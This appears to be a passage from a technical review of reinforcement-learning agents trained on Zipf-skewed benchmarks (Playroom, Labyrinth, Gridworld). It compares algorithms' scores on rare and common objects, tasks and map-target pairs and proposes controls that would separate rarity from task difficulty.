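In a less favourable comparison from the same study, the agent practised putting with only three of ten objects, and its success on the other seven fell to 0.63, again without any skew. Composition therefore depends heavily on how many different objects the agent practises with. In another experiment, agents learned to follow instructions such as "find something that is not a box". Their success on objects outside the "not" training was 0.40 after training with six objects, 0.60 with 40 and 0.78 with 100.

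The Playroom agent practised putting with ten objects, so some of its shortfall could have appeared even if all objects had been equally common. Skew may also harm composition indirectly, because the agent practises with less variety when a handful of objects dominate training, even though training includes all 50. The putting scores cannot separate these effects, because the researchers did not report how well the same agent could lift rare objects. If it fails to put a rare duck on the bed, the cause could be either not knowing which object is the duck or failing at the putting itself.

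### Reconstruction as an extra training signal

The most successful remedy was an auxiliary self-supervised loss, an extra training signal that needs no reward. The agent has to reconstruct its current image and instruction from its memory state, which pushes the network to use that state to represent what objects look like and which words it has read.

Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020), in *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, set out the method that the Playroom agents use. If x is the true brightness of a pixel in one colour channel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and x̂ is the reconstructed value, the image loss is

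L_image = −Σ [x log x̂ + (1 − x) log(1 − x̂)]

summed over the image. The language loss in the Playroom is

L_language = −Σ log q(word)

where q(word) is the probability that the decoder, the network producing the reconstruction, gives to each word of the actual instruction. Training minimises these losses together with the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss.

The reconstruction loss should help with rare objects because the agent can learn from it as soon as an object appears in a frame, whether or not that object is the target. The agent learns little about an object from the reward until it succeeds with it. By the calculation above, one of the ten rarest objects is in the room three times as often as one is the target. But the loss is an average over experience, so common objects dominate it too. It also does not directly teach the agent which name belongs to which object.

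Reconstructing both images and language raised IMPALA's rare score from 0.59 to 0.66 on lifting and from 0.49 to 0.58 on putting. Chan and colleagues report these gains as 12% and 18%, which are relative increases; the absolute gains are seven and nine percentage points. Reconstructing only images produced roughly half of the gain.

On lifting, the uniform score barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.64, which suggests that the benefit was specific to rare objects. On putting, it rose from 0.62 to 0.68, which means much of the improvement there was general. Oddly, the rare score on lifting is now slightly higher than the uniform score, even though the uniform test includes the most common objects, which the agent had surely mastered. This could be noise, given only three runs and a spread of 0.04 on the rare score, or it could reflect the different mixtures of objects in the two tests. A real benefit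 is likely because both tasks show a change in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

### Why predicting representations did not help

Chan and colleagues also tried an auxiliary loss adapted from BYOL (*Bootstrap your own latent*, 2020), a method for learning from unlabelled images. BYOL makes two altered versions of an image, for example by cropping it differently. An "online" network takes one version and predicts how a second, "target" network represents the other. The target network is a slowly updated copy of the online one. Unlike earlier methods, BYOL doesn't need to push the representations of different images apart, which requires large batches or a store of contrasting examples.

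Such a loss could suit a skewed world because it encourages the network to capture what stays the same about an object across views, without reproducing every pixel. In the Playroom, however, it lowered IMPALA's scores on lifting from 0.65 to 0.55 on the uniform test and from 0.59 to 0.53 on the rare one. On putting, it barely changed the medians, but the spread across runs was very wide, at 0.25 on the uniform test and 0.18 on the rare one.

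Chan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. They did not require representations to be consistent over time, and they did not tune the image alterations to the task. Later work supports the view that the details of such losses matter. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that having an agent predict its own future representations was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, found that adding this kind of prediction to the prediction of future images did not improve performance on its own. The combination worked once they inserted two small adapter layers, so that the shared representation did not have to satisfy both objectives directly. Neither paper used a Zipfian distribution, but their results make it unwise to conclude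 from one untuned version that all such methods fail on rare objects.

### Prioritised replay, memory and V-MPO

To test prioritised replay, the researchers removed it from R2D2, so the agent no longer trained more often on surprising transitions. On the putting task, the uniform score fell from 0.61 to 0.51 and the rare score from 0.44 to 0.36. Prioritised replay therefore seems to help, but not especially with rare objects, since the uniform score fell slightly more. The spread of R2D2's rare score was also 0.08, as large as the drop in that score.

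Replacing the LSTM with a transformer did not help. A transformer can look back over earlier steps and select the relevant ones. The researchers had some reason to expect an improvement, because large language models, which are transformers, can recall some rare training examples. But on rare objects the transformer agent scored 0.46 for lifting and 0.43 for putting, below the LSTM's 0.59 and 0.49. The putting scores varied widely between runs.

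In the 2020 naming study, a transformer had done well with the same reconstruction losses. Hill and colleagues gave three objects new nonsense names in every episode, let the agent look at each object and hear its name, and then asked it for one by name. Reconstruction raised the transformer's score from 0.32, which is no better than guessing, to 0.98. It raised an LSTM's score from 0.33 to only 0.61.

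The Playroom makes a different demand on memory, because object names stay the same across episodes and the useful evidence about a rare name lies in episodes from long ago. The transformer can't retrieve that evidence because its memory reaches back only to the start of the current episode. Adding reconstruction raised the transformer's lifting scores to 0.57 and 0.52 but lowered its putting scores. The transformer with reconstruction scored only 0.80 on putting common objects in training, so its low score on putting rare objects partly reflects a failure to master putting itself.

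These results provide little evidence about memory that lasts across episodes, which Chan and colleagues recommend trying next. Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues later built such a memory in *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments* (2025), but they tested it only on tasks with purely visual input, which excludes the Playroom.

V-MPO's scores deserve the least weight. It scored only 0.09 on putting in training, so its zeros on the putting tests don't show how rarity affects it. On lifting, it scored 0.97 in training, noticeably below the other algorithms. The researchers say they could not find better settings and advise caution in comparisons with V-MPO.

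### A reinforcement learner against a classifier

Chan and colleagues expected a supervised learner, which is shown the correct answer for every example, to do better on rare objects than a reinforcement learner. They designed a "finding" task to test this.

The agent starts each episode facing two objects, one on the left and one on the right, both drawn from a Zipfian distribution. It receives a name and must approach the matching object. The supervised baseline uses the same encoders, but it receives only the name and the first frame of the episode, and it predicts "left" or "right". It trains with a cross-entropy loss, which penalises it for giving the correct side a low probability. If the two objects are identical, either answer counts as correct.

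| | Training-weighted | Uniform | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner (IMPALA) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Supervised classifier | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The two score almost the same, and their median learning curves, plotted against the number of updates, are also very similar. The scores are again medians of three runs, taken between two and three million updates. Training beyond the 400,000 updates of the main experiments had therefore not removed the gap between common and rare objects.

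Both learners are also doing worse than the raw scores suggest, because choosing at random scores 0.50. If the rare test drew its two objects independently from the ten rarest, a tenth of its episodes would contain identical objects, raising the chance level to 0.55. If the training draws were independent with α = 3, about 70% of the training episodes would have contained two copies of the same object, and the learners could have learned nothing about names from them.

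The finding task involves no lifting or putting, and the classifier does not even have to move, but it is still far from perfect on rare objects. This suggests that much of the difficulty in the Playroom comes from connecting a rare name with the right object rather than from controlling the body.

### Do extra views make up for the handicap?

Chan and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the tie. Agent-driven skew may reduce the reinforcement learner's performance, but the learner also sees objects from many distances and angles as it walks towards them, which could make up for the skew.

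An experiment without skew supports the first half of this explanation. In the 2019 study, Hill and colleagues compared an agent with a classifier on instructions such as "find a red ball", using combinations of colour and shape absent from the training of both. The agent scored 1.00, while the classifier, which had a nearly identical network but was trained on single screenshots, scored 0.80. In the 2020 study, Hill and colleagues found that the agent's ability to handle new objects depended on retrieving several memories at once, which they interpret as a benefit of multiple views.

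So moving around can help a great deal. But for the explanation to hold in the Playroom, the benefit of extra views would have to almost exactly offset the harm from agent-driven skew, on both tests and throughout training. The researchers did not measure either effect separately, which they could have done by giving the classifier many frames from each episode or by preventing the agent from learning from anything after the first frame.

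A simpler explanation is that the finding task puts a reinforcement learner at little disadvantage. With only two options, even a random choice earns a reward half the time, and a failure reveals that the other object was correct, so exploration is hardly a problem. If so, the extra views may still have helped a little, but they had little disadvantage to offset.

Another limitation of the comparison is that it matches the two learners by number of updates, not by number of encounters with rare objects. Each agent update covers many steps from the same few episodes, while the classifier uses one frame from each episode. Depending on the batch sizes, one learner may have trained on many more different rare episodes than the other.

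Even with these doubts, the experiment weakens the claim that reinforcement learning itself is to blame. A network that received the correct answer every time still did much worse on rare objects than on common ones, so skewed data and ordinary gradient training are enough to produce the gap. Robots that learn by copying demonstrations have a similar problem. *Beyond the Majority* (2026) traces their failures on rare tasks mainly to poorer spatial reasoning. *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* (2026) finds that weak visual grounding, meaning a poor link between the instruction and the camera image, makes robots prone to choosing common actions in rare tasks.

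The experiment compared reinforcement learning with supervised learning only on the task where exploration matters least, so it does not rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of poor performance on rare objects in other tasks. Lifting and putting require long sequences of actions, and the experiment had no supervised learner for them. Reinforcement learning may well make rare objects even harder to learn in those tasks, but the Playroom results do not show how much.

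## Zipf's Labyrinth: thirty tasks met at unequal rates

Zipf's Labyrinth makes whole tasks rare instead of single objects. Chan and colleagues took DMLab-30, an existing suite of 30 first-person 3D tasks built on the engine of the video game Quake III Arena, and changed only how often the agent meets each task. The tasks vary widely. In some, the agent searches mazes or forages in natural-looking landscapes. In others, it follows written instructions, plays laser tag against scripted opponents or takes visual tests borrowed from psychology laboratories.

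### Two orders of the same tasks

The task frequencies follow Zipf's law with α = 1, a much milder skew than in the Playroom, where the exponents are 2 and 3. By calculation, the most common task takes up 25% of episodes, the top five 57%, and the rarest six together 5.5%. Even the thirtieth task comes up once in 120 episodes, a quarter as often as it would under equal sampling, so the agent never has to learn a task from a handful of visits.

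The ranks follow the suite's original list, which groups tasks by type, so tasks of the same type become common or rare together. Chan and colleagues trained agents on both this order ("forward") and its reverse to check that their results did not depend on the order.

For a reference point, one can look at the suite's first results. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, introduced both DMLab-30 and the IMPALA algorithm, and trained one agent on all 30 tasks with a fixed number of simulator copies for each. They put the tasks on a common scale with

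normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. They also capped each task at 1. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from the same year, gives the reason: without a cap, *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues, an agent could earn a high average from superhuman reactions on a few tasks. The last column below averages the published scores by family, and the shares are calculations.

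| Task family | Tasks | Share of episodes, forward | Share of episodes, reversed | Score of the evenly trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms (collecting, puzzles) | 5 | 57% | 4.5% | 0.39 |
| Language instructions | 4 | 14% | 4.3% | 0.82 |
| Laser tag | 4 | 8.8% | 5.2% | 0.19 |
| Natural landscapes | 3 | 5.0% | 4.7% | 0.50 |
| Sky mazes | 2 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 0.38 |
| Psychology tests | 4 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 0.19 |
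| Exploration | 8 | 7.6% | 68% | 0.72 |

In the forward order, the six rarest tasks are all exploration tasks. In the reversed order, they are the five room tasks and one language task.

Chan and colleagues suggest that this grouping may make the skew more harmful, because an agent that gets little practice on one task also gets little on related tasks. The grouping could also help, since practice on any one of the eight rare exploration tasks can help the agent with the others. Espeholt and colleagues found such transfer when training was spread evenly across tasks. Their joint agent averaged 49.4% of human level, while 30 specialists, each trained on a single task, averaged 44.5%. On one instruction-following task, the specialist did worse than random play, while the joint agent did much better.

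### The rare tasks score no worse than the rest

Chan and colleagues also normalise each agent's scores by the human scores from the *IMPALA* paper, so the results here are fractions of human performance instead of success rates. The protocol otherwise resembles the Playroom's, with three runs per agent.

| Agent | Forward: training-weighted | Uniform | Rare | Reversed: training-weighted | Uniform | Rare |
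|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA with LSTM | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| R2D2 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| IMPALA + image reconstruction | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| IMPALA + image and language reconstruction | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| IMPALA + BYOL | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| IMPALA, no memory | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
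| IMPALA with transformer | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| IMPALA with transformer + both reconstructions | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

IMPALA's rare score is slightly higher than its uniform score in both orders. Given those averages, its score on the 24 more common tasks must be about 0.31 in the forward order and 0.30 in the reversed order. Across all eight agents and both orders, the rare score is higher than the uniform score in nine cases, equal in one and lower in six, and all six are in the forward order.

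This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which says that performance on rare scenarios in all three environments is "consistently lower than in more frequent situations". In the Labyrinth, that is true only if one compares the rare score with the training-weighted score, where a single task accounts for a quarter of the total. Even then, it is not true of the two reversed agents that barely learned anything.

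The margins of error don't help in judging small differences between scores. IMPALA's forward training-weighted score is 0.55 ± 0.26, where the ± is the standard error across tasks rather than the spread across runs, as it was in the Playroom. It is large because the tasks differ greatly and one dominates the average. It doesn't show how much the score would change if the researchers retrained the agent.

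### Memory and auxiliary losses

Among the agents that learned their common tasks, the transformer did worst on rare ones, scoring 0.05 forward and 0.22 reversed. The LSTM did better than the transformer here, but worse in an earlier study where agents practised all tasks equally. That study, *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Song and colleagues, 2019), trained the gated transformer that Chan and colleagues adopted. On the same suite, it averaged 117.6% of human level, with scores uncapped, against 99.3% for an LSTM.

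Skew could explain the reversal, but so could other differences between the experiments. Parisotto and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with V-MPO, while the Labyrinth transformer had four layers and was trained with IMPALA. Transformers were also very sensitive to design details in Parisotto and colleagues' experiments, where a standard version without the gates scored only 5%.

Reconstructing the image and the instruction helped the LSTM agent only slightly. Its rare score rose from 0.32 to 0.34 forward and from 0.35 to 0.36 reversed, which Chan and colleagues report as gains of 3–6%. They suggest that reconstruction matters less here because the tasks depend less on telling types of object apart. But that explanation can't be complete, because the same losses raised the transformer's rare score from 0.05 to 0.29 forward and from 0.22 to 0.36 reversed. Since this brought the transformer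 only to about the LSTM's level, reconstruction may have mainly made up for the difficulty of training the transformer's memory from reward alone.

### Rarity mixed up with difficulty

A Labyrinth score depends on how often the agent met a task and how hard the task is. The agent trained on all tasks at equal rates scored 0.72 on exploration tasks and 0.19 on laser tag. Difficulty probably varies less in the Playroom, where the objects look different but the job is the same.

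As in the Playroom, the results tables contain no agent that trained evenly on the same tasks. Espeholt and colleagues' published scores for each task allow a rough substitute. Weighting them by the Labyrinth's frequencies gives the score that their agent would have got on each of the Labyrinth's tests:

| Test | Evenly trained IMPALA (2018) | IMPALA trained on the forward order | IMPALA trained on the reversed order |
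|---|---|---|---|
| Forward training frequencies | 0.47 | 0.55 | |
| Reversed training frequencies | 0.56 | | 0.45 |
| All 30 tasks equally | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Rarest six, forward | 0.70 | 0.32 | |
| Rarest six, reversed | 0.49 | | 0.35 |

In the forward order, the six rare tasks are much easier than average, so a rare score equal to the uniform score is a poor result, which comparing only those two scores hides. The skewed agent scores higher than the evenly trained one when tested at the training frequencies, but less than half as high on the rare tasks, as one would expect if rarity is harmful.

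In the reversed order, the agent spends 68% of its episodes on exploration, yet even at its own training frequencies it scores below the evenly trained agent (0.45 against 0.56). Skew might cause some of this by reducing the variety of practice, but a simpler explanation is that the agents differ in other ways. For example, Espeholt and colleagues tuned theirs automatically with a population of 24 copies, while Chan and colleagues tuned by hand. If such differences lower scores by about 20% on all tasks, the evenly trained agent's 0.49 on the rare tasks becomes 0.39, close to the observed 0.35. In the forward order, the same discount turns 0.70 into 0.56, still far above the observed 0.32. By this rough estimate, rarity lowered scores substantially in the forward order but little or not at all in the reversed order.

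Even the 2018 scores depend partly on which actions the agent had, not only on how difficult the tasks were. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) found in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that the original agent's action set made some tasks impossible. It could not look up or down, for instance, which a few of the psychology tests require, and it scored zero on two of them. With more actions, the same algorithm averaged 58.4% of human level instead of 49.4%.

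### Controls that would separate them

The most direct control would be a matching agent trained at α = 0, which the Playroom also lacked. Researchers could easily add one here, because the Labyrinth's software lets them change the training frequencies, and the comparison would show how much the skew helps or hurts performance on each task.

Rotating the task list would show whether the result depends on which tasks are rare. Shifting the list six places at a time gives five orders, and each task is among the rarest six in exactly one. One could then compare a task's score when it is rare with its score when it is common, which would largely cancel out its difficulty. With three runs per order, this takes 15 runs per agent. Rotation mostly keeps neighbouring tasks together, so one would also need some random shuffles to test whether making a whole family rare is worse than making a single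 task rare.

Plotting each task's score against its number of visits would also help. The thirtieth task needs four times as much total training to receive as many visits as it would under equal sampling. If its score then matches the one it reaches under equal sampling, rarity has only delayed learning. If its score is still lower, later training on other tasks may be overwriting what the agent learned. Chan and colleagues say that performance might keep improving slowly with longer training, so delay alone is a real possibility.

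### Reward scale is a second imbalance

Tasks can have unequal influence on training even when they are equally common. In an actor-critic method such as IMPALA, each update is proportional to G − v(x), where G is the return (the discounted total of later rewards) and v(x) is the value the network predicted. A task that awards more points therefore tends to cause larger updates.

Score scales differ widely across the tasks in DMLab-30. A human player scores 10 points on the first task in the forward order, collecting good objects, and 267.5 on the twenty-seventh, finding goals in small mazes. Multiplying points by frequency gives about 2.5 for both, so by this crude measure the two tasks influence the network equally, although the maze task is 27 times rarer. In the reversed order, the maze task is both more frequent and higher-scoring, and its influence is about 200 times that of the collecting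 task. Discounting, episode length and any rescaling of rewards would change these figures, but they show that episode counts alone do not determine a task's share of training.

PopArt, the method that Hessel and colleagues applied to this problem, gives each task i its own running mean μ_i and spread σ_i. After each stretch of experience from that task, it updates

μ_i ← (1 − κ)μ_i + κG

ν_i ← (1 − κ)ν_i + κG²

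σ_i = √(ν_i − μ_i²)

with κ = 0.0003. The network predicts a normalised value n_i(x), and the actual prediction is σ_i n_i(x) + μ_i. Training then uses

(G − μ_i)/σ_i − n_i(x)

in place of G − v(x), so a typical surprise has about the same size in every task.

The changing mean and spread would normally disturb the network's existing predictions. To prevent this, whenever they move from μ and σ to μ′ and σ′, PopArt changes the weights w and offset b of the final value layer to

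w′ = (σ/σ′)w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

which leaves every unnormalised prediction exactly as it was.

On DMLab-30's training tasks, the method raised IMPALA's average from 60.6% to 73.5% of human level. The gain was larger on 57 Atari games with their original scores, where the median rose from 0.3% to 107%. Giving each game its own value output without normalisation did not help, so the Atari improvement came from the normalisation.

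The IMPALA settings listed for the Labyrinth include no normalisation of this kind. R2D2 compresses large values, roughly by taking a square root, and its scores on rare tasks are close to IMPALA's. This suggests that reward scale did not cause the main result, but the evidence is weak because the two algorithms differ in many other ways.

PopArt would not remove the skew, because it makes each visit to a task count about equally and common tasks still get more visits. During training, though not at test time, it also needs to know which task each piece of experience came from, and the Zipfian benchmarks rule out such labels.

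### Equal practice is not neutral either

Recent work shows that an agent trained on many tasks can progress unevenly across them even when the tasks are equally common. *Injecting Imbalance Sensitivity for Multi-Task Learning* (2025) modifies CAGrad, a method for combining conflicting gradients, to account for this unevenness. On ten robot-arm tasks, the change raised the average success rate by more than 0.10 over ten runs.

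Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, change how often the agent practises each task. Their algorithm, DRATS, measures the gap g_i between a target return and the agent's current return on task i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then moves the sampling probabilities towards

q_i = exp(ηg_i) / (exp(ηg_1) + … + exp(ηg_N))

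At η = 0, every task is equally likely, while a large η puts nearly all practice on the task furthest from its target. In a set of six simulated bodies learning to move, DRATS gave the four-legged Ant 40–70% of the practice for the first 50 million steps. The other methods gave Ant about 30% or less and made no progress on it. Only DRATS mastered both Ant and Humanoid, the two hardest bodies. DRATS also improved the worst results on sets of ten and 50 robot-arm tasks, and it learned from less data than a version that sampled tasks equally and gave the difficult ones more weight in the objective.

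Corrado and colleagues also adjusted for reward scale separately within each task for every method they compared. They found that this made learning more efficient than a single adjustment across all tasks. Adjusting within each task requires task labels, as do PopArt and DRATS.

These results complicate the use of an evenly trained agent as the control for the Labyrinth. Equal sampling gives a hard task less practice than it needs, so a Zipfian order that put hard tasks first could beat it on those tasks. A small share of practice is not necessarily harmful either. In the experiments on moving bodies and robot arms, Corrado and colleagues set the minimum share for any task at a quarter of an equal share, almost exactly what the Labyrinth's rarest task receives. But DRATS cuts a task's share when the agent is close to the target for that task and raises it again if performance drops, whereas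 the Labyrinth keeps the share fixed however badly the agent is doing.

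## Zipf's Gridworld: rare goals inside rare maps

Zipf's Gridworld is a set of small two-dimensional maps on which an agent has to find a target object among twenty. Only the map and the target change between episodes, whereas the Labyrinth has thirty different tasks. Some maps come up much more often than others, and on each map some objects are the target much more often than others, so an episode can combine a rare map with a rare target. The Gridworld also takes the least compute of the three environments that Chan and colleagues built. It runs at about 4,700 frames per second on a single processor thread, roughly five times as fast as the Labyrinth.

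### Four hundred fixed problems

Each of the 20 maps has a fixed layout of nine rooms and 20 objects. On any given map, the agent always starts from the same square, and every object keeps its position, shape and colour. The agent sees the 7 × 7 block of squares around it, with a picture of the target in the top-left corner, so it doesn't need to learn object names. It can step to any of the eight neighbouring squares. Touching the target earns a reward. The episode ends without a reward if the agent touches any other object or reaches 100 steps, although the objects are so close together that even an agent moving at random would usually touch one sooner.

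During training, the environment draws a map from a Zipfian distribution with α = 2 and then draws the target in the same way from the objects on that map. If the map has rank i and the target has rank j, the pair comes up with probability

p(i, j) = 1 / (Z² × (ij)²), where Z = 1 + 1/2² + … + 1/20² ≈ 1.596

Multiplying two skewed distributions gives a much more skewed one, as these calculations from the formula show:

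| Map-and-target pairs | Number of pairs | Share of training episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest target on the commonest map | 1 | 39% |
| Five commonest targets on the five commonest maps | 25 | 84% |
| All pairs with ij of 20 or more | 340 | 4.2% |
| Four rarest targets on the four rarest maps | 16 | 1 in 18,000 |
| Rarest target on the rarest map | 1 | 1 in 400,000 |

The uniform test draws equally from all 400 pairs of map and target. The rare test uses only the four rarest targets on the four rarest maps, which is 20% of the targets and 20% of the maps but only 4% of the pairs.

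### How little of the tail reaches the network

R2D2, the replay-based agent, updates its network on 32 stored sequences at a time. If each sequence came from a single episode and R2D2 sampled them uniformly, it would draw a sequence from the rare test's 16 pairs about once in 570 updates, and one from the rarest pair about once in 12,700. A buffer of 100,000 sequences would hold five or six from the 16 pairs combined, and about 78% of the time it would hold none from the rarest pair. R2D2 actually uses prioritised replay, which can draw a rare sequence more often, but only while that sequence is still in the buffer.

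IMPALA learns from experience more or less as it arrives. Chan and colleagues scored their agents between two and three million updates. Each IMPALA update used at least one stretch of 128 steps, and no episode lasts longer than 100 steps, so by two million updates the agent had played at least 2.5 million episodes. About 140 would have involved one of the 16 rare pairs, and about six would have involved the rarest pair. The true numbers are probably several times higher, because updates normally use many stretches and most episodes are short.

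Rewards are rarer than visits, since an agent that touched objects at random would be right about one time in 20. It would need around eight million episodes on average to earn its first reward for the rarest pair. Some failures in the rare test may therefore involve routes that the agent never got right, rather than routes it learned and then forgot.

### The scores

| Agent | Training-weighted | Uniform | Rare | Rare score × 16 pairs |
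|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA with LSTM | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 3.8 |
| IMPALA + image reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 4.6 |
| IMPALA + BYOL | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| IMPALA, no memory | not given | 0.77 | 0.13 | 2.1 |
| IMPALA with transformer | not given | 0.82 | 0.22 | 3.5 |
| IMPALA with transformer + reconstruction | not given | 0.70 | 0.23 | 3.7 |
| R2D2 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.9 |

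Every agent does far worse on the rare pairs than on the full set, so the Gridworld supports the paper's general conclusion much more clearly than the Labyrinth does. But these agents also learned a good deal of the tail. Only 60 of the 400 pairs come up more than about once in 1,000 episodes, and those 60 count for 15% of the uniform score. To reach its uniform score of 0.69, IMPALA must have succeeded on at least 63% of the other 340 pairs, even if it always succeeded on those 60. Its performance drops off somewhere among the pairs that occur once in tens or hundreds of thousands of episodes.

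IMPALA also had trouble with common situations. The 340 less common pairs make up only 4.2% of training, so failing at all of them would cost 4.2 percentage points. IMPALA lost 15 points, at least ten of which must come from the 60 most common pairs. In the Playroom, by contrast, it failed only about one training episode in 1,000. In Zipf's Gridworld, adding image reconstruction recovered 14 of the 15 points lost in training. It also added 11 points on the uniform test and five on the rare one. Chan and colleagues report these last two gains as relative improvements of 16% and 20%, which makes the gain on the rare test look larger, although it was smaller in absolute terms.

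The training scores of R2D2 and the BYOL agent are worse than they look. An agent could score 0.63 in training by ignoring the picture of the target and learning one route per map, to that map's most common target. It would score 0.05 on the uniform test and zero on the rare test. R2D2's training score of 0.67 is barely above 0.63, although its uniform score of 0.35 shows that it makes some use of the picture. Neither agent had mastered the common pairs, so their low scores on the rare test are weak evidence about the effect of rarity itself.

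### A better uniform score without a better rare score

Replacing the LSTM with a transformer raised the uniform score from 0.69 to 0.82, the highest of any agent, while the rare score went from 0.24 to 0.22. Removing the memory raised the uniform score to 0.77 and cut the rare score to 0.13. A researcher choosing by the rare score instead of the uniform score would pick the agent with image reconstruction over the transformer, and the LSTM over no memory.

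The two scores can differ like this because the rare pairs carry little weight in the uniform average, which mostly reflects the other 384 pairs. If IMPALA's rare score rose from 0.24 to a perfect 1, its uniform score would rise by only three points, less than the five-point spread that the paper reports across its runs.

### What sixteen pairs can resolve

The map, starting square and target position never vary, so an agent whose behaviour has settled will tend to reach a given target nearly always or hardly ever. The rare score then moves in steps of about six points, one for each of the 16 pairs. IMPALA's 0.24 corresponds to roughly four pairs, and the five-point gain from reconstruction to less than one. Scores can fall between steps because the agents choose their actions partly at random and the published figures are medians over time.

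Running more test episodes does not help much, because a test of 1,000 episodes repeats each of the 16 pairs about 62 times. The pairs also differ in difficulty, since one target may be near the start and another several rooms away. If the 16 were a random sample from a large collection of equally rare pairs, a score of 0.25 would have a standard error of about 0.11, and more if pairs on the same map tend to succeed or fail together. Comparisons between agents are somewhat safer, because all the agents face the same pairs and some of the luck cancels out.

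A researcher could do better by keeping the maps and reshuffling which maps and targets are rare. Over several shuffles, the rare test would cover many more than 16 pairs, and the researcher could separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty, as rotating the task list would allow in the Labyrinth. The Gridworld runs fast enough to make this practical.

### Remembering a route or finding the object

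Chan and colleagues describe the Gridworld as a test of whether agents can generalise from skewed experience to uniform distributions. They also point out that an agent can solve it by memorising the sequence of actions from each map's start to each target. A table of 400 routes would score 100% on every test, but would be useless for the Playroom's putting task, which tests agents on rare objects in combinations they never practised.

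Researchers who study generalisation usually define it more strictly. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines one set of contexts for training and another for testing, where a context is whatever fixes the details of an episode. The generalisation gap is performance on the training contexts minus performance on the test contexts. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the test measures true generalisation only if the two sets do not overlap. In the Gridworld, a context is a map and a target, and all 400 occur in training, so IMPALA's drop from 0.85 to 0.24 is not a generalisation gap in this sense.

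An agent can succeed by memorising, but because it sees a picture of its target, it could instead learn a general skill: walk from room to room without touching anything, and stop at the object that matches the picture. An agent with that skill would do well even on a map-target pair it had never met. Between these two, the agent could learn where a rare map's other objects are while fetching a more common target there. It visits the four rarest maps in about one episode in 135, usually to fetch each map's most common target.

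The results suggest that the agents relied heavily on familiar routes, since a good general searcher would not do so much worse on the rare pairs. The memoryless agent's results also fit this explanation. It cannot keep track of which rooms it has searched, but it can learn which way to step from each familiar view, and it scored 0.77 on the uniform test. Its low score on the rare pairs would make sense if the LSTM agent sometimes falls back on searching when it doesn't know the way, but with three runs and 16 pairs, this is only a guess.

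*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), a paper on supervised learning, defines an example as memorised if the learner gets it right after training on it but probably would not have done so otherwise. To test for this in the Gridworld, one could train a second agent that never meets the 16 rare pairs. If the second agent also scored 0.24 on them, the original agent's successes would not depend on having trained on those pairs. If it scored close to zero, those successes would all count as memorised.

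The same paper argues that memorising may be necessary for near-optimal accuracy on long-tailed data, because there are too few examples of an unusual case to predict it in any other way. Retention is therefore worth testing for its own sake. It may also help with the skill that the putting task requires, since *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can help a model combine them in new ways. An agent must remember rare objects to combine them, but it could remember them without being able to combine them, so a high rare score in the Gridworld would not be evidence of composition.

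### Success against visits

A single training run in the Gridworld contains 400 problems of the same type, with frequencies ranging from 39% to one in 400,000. This is the environment's most useful feature, but published studies have made almost no use of it. A researcher could record how often the agent meets each map-object pair, test all 400 separately at intervals, and plot success against the number of visits. Chan and colleagues publish learning curves against the number of updates, and averages over all pairs and over the rare 16, but they don't plot success against visits. In the nearest published result, Fernandes and colleagues mapped success for every pair in a smaller version with ten maps and ten objects.

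Such a curve would show where learning starts to fail, which two averages cannot do. It could also separate the effect of a rare map from that of a rare target, because a pair's frequency depends only on the product of its two ranks. Six pairs have a product of 20, and each comes up about once in 1,000 episodes. One is the rarest target on the most common map, where the agent knows the layout well but has a strong habit of going elsewhere. Another is the most common target on the rarest map, where the agent seldom sees the layout but usually has to fetch that object. Habit would be the more likely cause if the agent did much worse on the first pair, and unfamiliar surroundings if it did worse on the second. The standard rare test cannot distinguish these causes, because both the map and the target are always rare.

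### Success against α

The paper also reports no results for other values of α, although its authors say that the training distribution is easy to change. The range is very wide:

| α | Commonest pair | The 16 rare pairs together | Rarest pair | Visits to the 16 pairs in 2.5 million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1 in 25 | 1 in 400 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1 in 275 | 1 in 5,200 | 9,100 |
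| 2 | 39% | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 140 |
| 3 | 69% | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 92 million | 0.7 |

Training at α = 0 would provide a comparison with evenly trained agents, which the Playroom and Labyrinth results also lack. At α = 3, the rare test would use pairs that most agents had never encountered, unless training lasted much longer.

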